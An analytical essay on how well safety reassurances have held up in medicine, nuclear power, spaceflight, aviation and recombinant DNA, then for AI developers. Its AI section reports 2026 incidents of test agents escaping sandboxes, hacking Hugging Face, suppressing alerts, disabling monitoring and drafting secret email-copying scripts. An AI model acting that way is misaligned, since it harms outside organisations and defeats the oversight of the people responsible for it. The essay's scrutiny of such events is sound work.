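A withdrawal means that the judgment behind the approval no longer holds. A new boxed warning means that the label understated a serious risk, though doctors may still have good reason to prescribe the drug. The maker had usually reported only that its trials did not find the harm, without denying that it existed. A trial of 3,000 patients will usually miss a harm that affects one in 10,000.

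Harms from drugs can take years to surface. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how drugs move from animal tests to approval, cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. That study estimated a 20 percent chance that a drug would receive a new boxed warning or be withdrawn within 25 years.

Drugs approved on less evidence seem to need more correction. The same review reports that drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, of which 36, or 69 percent, had some later safety action. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 32 percent because it includes routine additions to the label's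 list of warnings, which the 32 percent leaves out. Six of the 52 received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

Drug makers' reassurances also have a better track record than their private hopes, because regulators stop most failures before anyone can buy them. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most of the others do not work well enough, but some are dangerous, even though their makers had thought them worth testing.

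### What the Rasmussen report predicted

In nuclear power, an estimate published in 1975 can be compared with half a century of experience. It grew out of an earlier estimate based on little evidence. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, considered an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

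The AEC later hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper calculation. His team started with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. For each system, they worked backwards to the broken valves, operator mistakes and maintenance errors that could disable it. If a pipe burst once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling failed one time in 100, that path would lead to a core melting once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team estimated thousands of such paths and added them up.

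The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By then, American commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. At 95 percent confidence, that record could rule out only risks higher than about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so nearly all of the reassurance came from the calculation.

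The summary estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the team had considered every possible accident, but said the team was unlikely to have missed one that would change the result much.

According to Thomas Wellock, the historian of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The summary of the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* presented the low probabilities with an assurance that hid how uncertain they were. In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's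 "soothing tones". The NRC disavowed the summary two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident damaged the summary's credibility but restored confidence in the method. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The team had also predicted that a typical core melt would kill nobody outside the plant, which fits what happened. This kind of calculation can be useful for finding weak points even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

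### Expected and observed meltdowns

By 17 January 2026, according to the IAEA, the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years. At one core melt in 20,000, the expected number is 1.03. The observed number depends on what counts:

| What counts as one event | Observed | Reactor-years per event | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 6,900 | 3 |
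| A melted core: the same accidents, with three cores at Fukushima | 5 | 4,100 | 5 |
| A melted core, including partial melts at Greifswald and Saint-Laurent | 8 | 2,600 | 8 |

If the estimate were right, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of three or more accidents, so having three when about one was expected is only suggestive evidence against it. Five independent melts would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 240, but a single tsunami caused three of the five. The study also allowed for its accident probabilities being wrong by a factor of five in either direction. At the pessimistic end, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, about five melts would be expected.

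Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, made a similar comparison using the higher risk of one in 10,000, the most cautious of the usual figures for reactors cooled by ordinary water. They expected about one core-damage accident up to then and found between three and five. For large releases of radioactive material, they expected 0.1 and found two to four. They warned that these numbers were too small to support broad conclusions.

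The 1975 study seems to have judged the worst accidents less accurately than the number of meltdowns. Its largest estimate of property damage was $14 billion, or roughly $75 billion in 2022 prices, at odds of about one in a billion per reactor per year. In 2022, a Tokyo court awarded damages over Fukushima of nearly $100 billion at the exchange rate of the time, though the award was later overturned on appeal. Sornette and colleagues found that accident models in the same tradition underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by about a hundredfold.

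### Which reactors?

Critics and defenders of nuclear power publish very different meltdown rates, mostly because they count different accidents. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts three significant accidents at nuclear power plants in over 20,000 reactor-years. But the same page describes a partial core melt in 1989 at Greifswald in East Germany, in a power reactor that never restarted. Physics Today lists two accidents at the Saint-Laurent plant in France that rate 4 on the seven-level international scale, and some fuel melted in both.

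Critics include more accidents in their counts. Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from a campaigning group, quotes the Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, who counted 23 core melts in 14,767 reactor-years, or one in 642. The World Nuclear Association's page lists about 16, most of them in military or experimental reactors. The 14,767 reactor-years cover only power plants, so any melt in a military reactor adds an accident to the count without adding that reactor's operating time. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers did the same on a smaller scale when it included the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, a military reactor that made plutonium, and got one meltdown in about 4,600 reactor-years.

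Counting more reactors can also lower the rate. *WASH-1400* (1981), titled after the Rasmussen report's official number, compared the report's 1975 figure with the record of American, worldwide and US Navy reactors and concluded that the figure could not be too low. The paper predates the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents.

Rasmussen's team had studied American water-cooled reactors, so the estimate can also be checked against those alone. A fleet of 100 reactors running from 1975 to 2026 would have built up about 5,000 reactor-years. The estimate implies an average of 0.25 melts over that period, and there was one. If the estimate were right, at least one melt would still happen by chance more than a fifth of the time, so the American record neither refutes the estimate nor does much to confirm it.

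After a nuclear accident, people in other countries commonly respond that they do not build or operate reactors that way, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. They had a point about Chernobyl, since the Soviet design differed greatly from Western ones, but Fukushima's reactors were an American design.

Counts that end at an accident also make the rate look high, and many published rates date from 2011, just after Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years. There has been no core melt in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. If their rate had continued, the chance of that would have been only about one in five, which is mild evidence that the rate has fallen.

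Researchers disagree about whether the nuclear industry has learned from experience. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but that each incident was as likely as before to become a disaster. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed 174 accidents since 1946 and found that the rate of costly ones had fallen since the 1970s. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total damage, and they estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years. They attached enormous uncertainty to that forecast, which depends heavily on Fukushima.

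### Rockets

Rockets fail often enough for the rate to be measured, and new ones fail most often. Of the nearly 2,900 flights on record, 121 failed. At Feynman's figure of one failure in 50 for mature solid-fuel rockets, about 58 would have failed. More than half of the failures therefore came from the extra risk of early flights, when engineers were still discovering design errors. A builder who quotes the reliability of mature rockets for a first launch understates the risk.

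Shuttle managers claimed a loss rate of one in 100,000 flights. The actual rate was two in 135, about 1,500 times higher, which is a much larger error than Rasmussen's.

### Why airliners come close

Regulators allow each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on past experience, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by system failures. They wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and divided the allowance equally among them.

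No manufacturer can show by testing that failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or one aircraft flying day and night for about 340,000 years. Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that models cannot show it either. Someone has to judge whether a test is close enough to real service and whether the model includes everything that matters, and errors in those judgments can stay hidden until an aircraft crashes. On this argument, nobody should be able to build machines as reliable as jetliners, or know that they had.

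Yet airliners have become very safe. Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. A modern airliner in regular service flies a million miles in less than a year.

Downer's explanation is that the industry learned from its failures. Airlines fly enormous numbers of hours, investigators study the crashes and near misses, and manufacturers change the design. They change it slowly, so a new airliner resembles the last one closely enough that most of what engineers learned still applies. In 1954, for instance, investigators traced the break-up of two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and later designers took that into account. Downer attributes airliners' safety mostly to what the industry learned over decades of service, some of it from fatal crashes,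 though the certification calculations get the credit.

He concludes that the safety of jetliners should make us doubt claims of extreme reliability for other technologies. Reactors are few, their designs vary, and nobody would accept a few dozen meltdowns in order to learn from them. The world's power reactors have run for about 180 million hours in total, and the world's airliners fly that many hours in a few years.

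Nuclear incidents fell after Chernobyl, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because reactor operators evidently learned something from a small number of accidents and many minor faults. But learning to prevent small incidents is easier than showing that a meltdown will happen less than once in a million years, and Downer mainly doubts claims about such rare events.

Aviation can also lose its advantage. When Boeing added new software to the 737 MAX, the long service of earlier 737s was little evidence about the part that had changed. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024 as an ominous anomaly, because a simple, preventable error had endangered a flight.

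### A reassurance that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes, such as those from a tumour virus, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better.

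About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk work needed ordinary good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

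The scientists' assurance that research could go ahead safely under these conditions has held for half a century. Laboratories worldwide use the technique, companies have sold insulin made with it since 1982, and no recombinant organism that escaped from research is known to have caused an outbreak of disease. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial after doctors gave him an engineered virus, but the Asilomar agreement did not address the risks of treating patients.

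It is harder to say why the reassurance held. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may never have been much danger. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. Either way, the people who stood to gain from the research had raised the problem themselves, stopped work, and attached conditions to their reassurance that outsiders could check. This case was chosen because it was a success, so it cannot show that the approach usually works, just as six disasters cannot show that reassurances usually fail.

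### The range

| Field | Claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, 2001–2010 | Benefits outweigh the known risks | 1.4% withdrawn over safety; 32% had some serious safety action |
| Power reactors | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Melts 3 to 8 times as frequent |
| Space Shuttle | One loss in 100,000 flights | Losses about 1,500 times as frequent |
| Airliners | One systems-caused catastrophe in ten million hours | Long record close to the target, with the 737 MAX a clear exception |
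| Recombinant DNA | Research safe under agreed precautions | No known outbreak in 50 years |

These results cannot be averaged into one number, because the medicine figure is the share of claims that failed, while the reactor and Shuttle figures each measure how far off one claim was. The results also come from fields with regulators and good records, which may make builders more careful, but good records expose failures that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

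How often reassurances fail depends heavily on the kind of claim. Absolute claims tend to fail over time, because every year of operation is another chance to refute them. Before Chernobyl, B. A. Semenov, the IAEA's head of safety, called a serious loss-of-coolant accident in reactors of that type "practically impossible", according to the physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in Nuclear Monitor.

Numerical claims seem to do worse the further they go beyond experience. Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 was 100 times lower than the rate that 200 reactor-years could have revealed, and it was off by a factor of three to eight. The Shuttle managers' figure went about 4,000 times beyond their 24 flights, and it was off by a factor of about 1,500. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the difference may also reflect that Rasmussen calculated his figure while the managers relied on judgment. But the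 pattern is a reason to be wary of the newest reactor estimates. The French company Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors. Today's 415 operating reactors would have to run for more than 11,000 years without a meltdown to confirm a rate that low.

Claims that nobody has found any harm often fail mildly, as the third of medicines with later safety actions shows, but seldom so badly that the product has to be withdrawn. Promises about what a company will do are the hardest to score. Of 110 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 61 came with at least one commitment by the company to do further research, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the commitments that companies kept.

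Reassurances have been most reliable for technologies with long service, many nearly identical units, and failures that people can see and investigate. Airliners have all three. Reactors have visible failures but few units and varied designs, and the Shuttle had only five orbiters and 135 flights. Leaded gasoline had decades of service and millions of identical gallons, but its makers' reassurance survived for half a century because children harmed by lead looked much like other children.

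## What have AI developers assured the public, and how has it turned out?

AI developers have broken or withdrawn some of their most specific safety promises, and in 2026 experimental AI systems at several companies got out of the test environments meant to contain them. The developers' claims that their products add little to the risk of a catastrophe remain untested. The record is short, since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas cigarette makers had decades to keep or break their word. Driverless taxis probably have the most complete accident statistics of any AI product. One taxi company's safety claim has held up so far, and another misled its regulators.

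### What the companies mean by "safety"

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word "safety" in public. They searched each company's website for seven terms, including "harm", "trust" and "mitigation", and collected 75 documents by July 2025, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces. They labelled passages by theme and compared the wording across the documents.

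The companies mostly described safety as a continuing process of identifying risks, testing the model, releasing it gradually, learning from what users do with it and starting again. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The companies also assigned responsibility to users, governments and civil society as well as themselves. De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility but left unclear who would face consequences after an accident.

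A claim about a company's process is much harder to refute than a claim about its product, because no accident disproves the claim that the company learns from each release. If the company fixes the fault afterwards, the accident even looks like evidence that the process works.

AI developers who say they can't foresee every problem and will learn from use have a good defence, because what they say is true. Nobody can predict everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot, and airliners became safe largely because their makers learned from failures in service. White Star's passengers would have been better off with a company that admitted the limits of its tests. But learning from failures is only reassuring when the failures are small enough to learn from, and the same AI companies warn that some AI failures could be catastrophic.

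The study did not compare AI developers with drug companies or airlines, so it can't show that AI developers are vaguer. The paper describes the work as formative and interpretive, and one author labelled most of the documents alone. The sample also depended on which pages a search engine returned.

### The ledger

Some assurances are specific enough to score. The table marks broken promises separately from failed reassurances, since a company can break a promise without causing harm.

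| Kind | Date | Who said what | Outcome so far | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | July 2023 | OpenAI: 20% of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling advanced AI | Broken, according to unnamed insiders; OpenAI disputes the terms | No |
| Conduct | September 2023 | Anthropic: no training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Only the wording |
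| Conduct | August 2026 | OpenAI: "more isolated" test environments | An agent got out again in September, and OpenAI noticed sooner | Only through OpenAI's own reports |
| Containment | Before July 2026 | OpenAI: tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, in California's summary | Failed, July 2026 | Not until its agents attacked another company |
| Risk rating | April 2025 | OpenAI: its o3 model was below the "High" danger threshold for biological weapons | Untested | Partly |
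| Risk rating | October 2025 | Anthropic: very low risk that its models would sabotage its work in ways that lead to catastrophe | Untested | Partly |
| General | May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: benefits so far "vastly outweigh the risks" | Too vague to score | No |
| General | September 2025 | Bret Taylor, OpenAI: "Safety is our highest priority" | Disputed by several states | No |
| Driverless cars | October 2023 | Cruise: its account of an accident | False, as Cruise admitted in 2024 | Yes, with the full video |
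| Driverless cars | 2025 | Waymo: far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | Held in the published figures | Largely |

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Researchers in this field need a lot of computing power to train and test models, so the size of the commitment indicated how seriously the company took the problem.

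The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never received close to 20 percent. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in another Fortune article, 2024). According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

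In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that its commitment covered safety work across the whole company over several years, and that it had never meant the computing power for one team alone. The terms were vague. Quartz reported that one person had told Fortune that OpenAI had not settled whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year.

Even the modest reading is hard to reconcile with the reports. At 5 percent a year, a team that existed for about ten months should have received about 4 percent. If the New Yorker's percentage refers to the same total, the team got less than half of that. The other safety teams may have received the rest, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power, so outsiders can't tell.

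The 20 percent pledge was also smaller than most readers probably realized. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, it could keep the promise with 2 percent of the new total.

The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge comes mainly from unnamed people, some of whom may have been unhappy when they left. But OpenAI could have answered them with a number, and its letter instead argued about what the pledge covered.

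### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first document in which an AI company set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

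The policy had an escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed across versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. From then on, the pledge depended on how competitors behaved. Many people nevertheless took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. People still dispute how strong the pledge ever was, and some critics think Anthropic now understates its strength.

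Anthropic dropped the language on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that a company that stops alone falls behind, leaves the lead to less careful developers and loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Another reason Anthropic gave was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. The company had this incentive every time it judged that a model fell short of a threshold. That doesn't make those judgments wrong, but Anthropic now recognises that the policy could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

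Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but later accepted much of it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it won't honor. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. It still commits to its existing safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It moved a much harder goal, protecting its models from theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

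This is a better record than that of Philip Morris, whose executives kept promising to stop selling a harmful product long after the Surgeon General had found that it killed people. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly and explained why. But the pledge mattered to the public only if it would hold when stopping had serious drawbacks, and Anthropic rewrote it because stopping alone would have them. People who relied on the pledge in 2023 therefore had less protection than they thought.

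### Tests that did not stay isolated

An AI *agent* is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. Developers test whether agents can break into computers, and they often reduce the usual safeguards to learn the most a model could do. The sealed test environment, or *sandbox*, then has to protect everyone else.

In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced an intrusion. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

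California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had "assured the public" that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that over several weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has tested these claims. But if OpenAI did give that assurance, its own dates show that the assurance was false, because it noticed the attack six days after it ended and constant oversight would have caught it sooner.

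OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These disclosures are a reasonable answer to the charge that it concealed the attack, but they don't show that an earlier assurance about control was sound.

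OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and on 26 August promised measures including "more isolated" test environments and more spending on the ability to intervene quickly, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until staff intervened. OpenAI's detection had improved a great deal since July, but the isolation it promised had failed within 25 days.

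Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

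### How many incidents?

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The count may include anything from a serious break-in to an agent opening a web page it should not have.

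The figure of 80 incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were run. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would suggest that the sandbox hardly worked, while 80 in ten million would suggest that faults were rare. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September, which suggests that the total will depend heavily on what each company decides to count.

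Outside investigators uncovered some of the known incidents. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attempts on Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics were similar. OpenAI found that its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but had reached only public information.

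In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the same problem in November, saying that escaped agents had taken over "a big chunk" of the company's own computing infrastructure.

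Other developers had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anthropic blamed faults in the test environment. Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) said more broadly that companies needed better controls over what their agents could reach. In another case, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example jobs on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it.

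The evidence about Meta is thinner. In a short news article, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left test environments and reached real organisations. The article also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That rate, about 8 percent, depends on which tasks the testers chose, so it can't be applied to companies' tests.

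The known damage so far is small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets that were apparently connected with the tests they were taking, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The assurance that developers could keep experimental agents inside a test failed in 2026. The incidents are weaker evidence about released products, which have safeguards that developers remove or reduce for this kind of testing.

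### Ratings that nobody has tested

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that reports its tests and its judgment of the risks. In many system cards, the developer states that the model has not crossed some threshold of danger. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its o3 model was below the "High" threshold for helping people make biological weapons, though it thought its models were close. Three months later, as a precaution, it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High. In May 2025 Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

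These decisions show that the companies' tests can produce unwelcome results. If a developer always found its models safe, its assurances would give the public no information. But nobody can yet tell whether the judgments were right. Suppose a model doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of no attack over three years would still be more than 99 percent, almost the same as without the model. The lack of an attack since April 2025 is therefore very weak evidence about whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly.

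Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. In February 2026 it replaced that threshold, and a higher one, with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company could now truthfully say that a model has "not crossed the threshold" for speeding up AI research, even if the same model would have crossed the old one.

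Anthropic also rates risks directly. In October 2025 it published a report on whether its models might sabotage its work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low, though not completely negligible. In February 2026 it committed to publishing a report on overall risk every three to six months. These reports will also cover models used only inside the company if it thinks they pose significant extra risk. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat some of the tests behind such a rating, and a few evaluation organisations have done so. They can't check the rest, which depends on the company's account of how it monitors its models and who can use them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the published version.

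### "Safety is our highest priority"

Executives often make broader claims that no accident could disprove. Altman told the US Congress in 2023 that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had deployed so far "vastly outweigh the risks". There is no agreed way to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its harms, and his claim did not cover later products.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in September 2025 that safety was the company's highest priority. He was responding to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had written that whatever safeguards ChatGPT had "did not work", according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). In August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died in April had sued the company. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney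 General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of suppressing internal warnings and deceiving the public about the dangers. By November, at least eight states had sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

These lawsuits may show whether particular safeguards worked, but they are less likely to settle whether a company put safety first. Only the choices it makes when safety conflicts with another goal can show its priorities, and it makes most of those choices in private.

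Other executives have dismissed the danger itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that spreading doomsday scenarios about AI was irresponsible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that worries about AI threatening humanity's survival were nonsense. Both had a stake in the answer, but LeCun also argued on technical grounds that current kinds of language models can't reach human-level intelligence. Their claims concern systems that nobody had built when they spoke, so the incidents of 2026 neither confirm nor refute them.

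In autumn 2026 OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the model had improved greatly at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said that "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment."

Holding back a finished product costs money, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement about them. OpenAI withheld the model after the Hugging Face attack, when a release that went wrong would have been especially damaging to the company. Either concern for safety or fear of regulators and lawsuits could explain the decision. The difference may not matter much to the public as long as the fear lasts. Outsiders couldn't run OpenAI's tests on the withheld model, so the public had to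 take the company's word for the bad result, as it had for the good ones.

### Two driverless taxi companies

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared making AI safe to making cars safe. They wrote that society made the technology "resilient enough for widespread use" with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, rather than stopping people from driving. The comparison is also useful because police and insurers have recorded crashes for decades, so others can check a company's claim that its software drives better than people do.

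In July 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran full-page newspaper advertisements telling readers that humans are terrible drivers and that its cars had far fewer collisions. On 2 October, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

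The next day Cruise staff met regulators to explain what had happened. They had a video that included the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging themselves, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had not seen that part of the video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that the staff had intended to let the video show the dragging, but a poor internet connection had interfered with playing it. They also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the next month.

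The assurance that failed was Cruise's account of the accident. The accident itself did not disprove the advertisements, since a fleet can have fewer collisions than human drivers and still injure somebody, and a human driver had caused the first impact. The lawyers' findings fit both explanations of how a false account arises. Poor judgment and a bad connection may explain the meeting, but not why the written report left out the dragging.

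Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published much more evidence. In 2025 its researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the result depends on the choice of human benchmark, because police records miss many minor crashes. But federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo publishes its data, so independent researchers can redo the comparison with a different benchmark.

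Waymo's published data don't yet support every claim people make about its safety. American drivers kill about 1.3 people for every 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused less than one death over the miles the data cover. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars kill fewer people, Waymo would need more than 200 million miles without a death. The published miles also came from particular cities and almost entirely from ordinary streets, and Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

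A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district had found the violations on its bus cameras.

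## Do AI developers' assurances belong with these cases?

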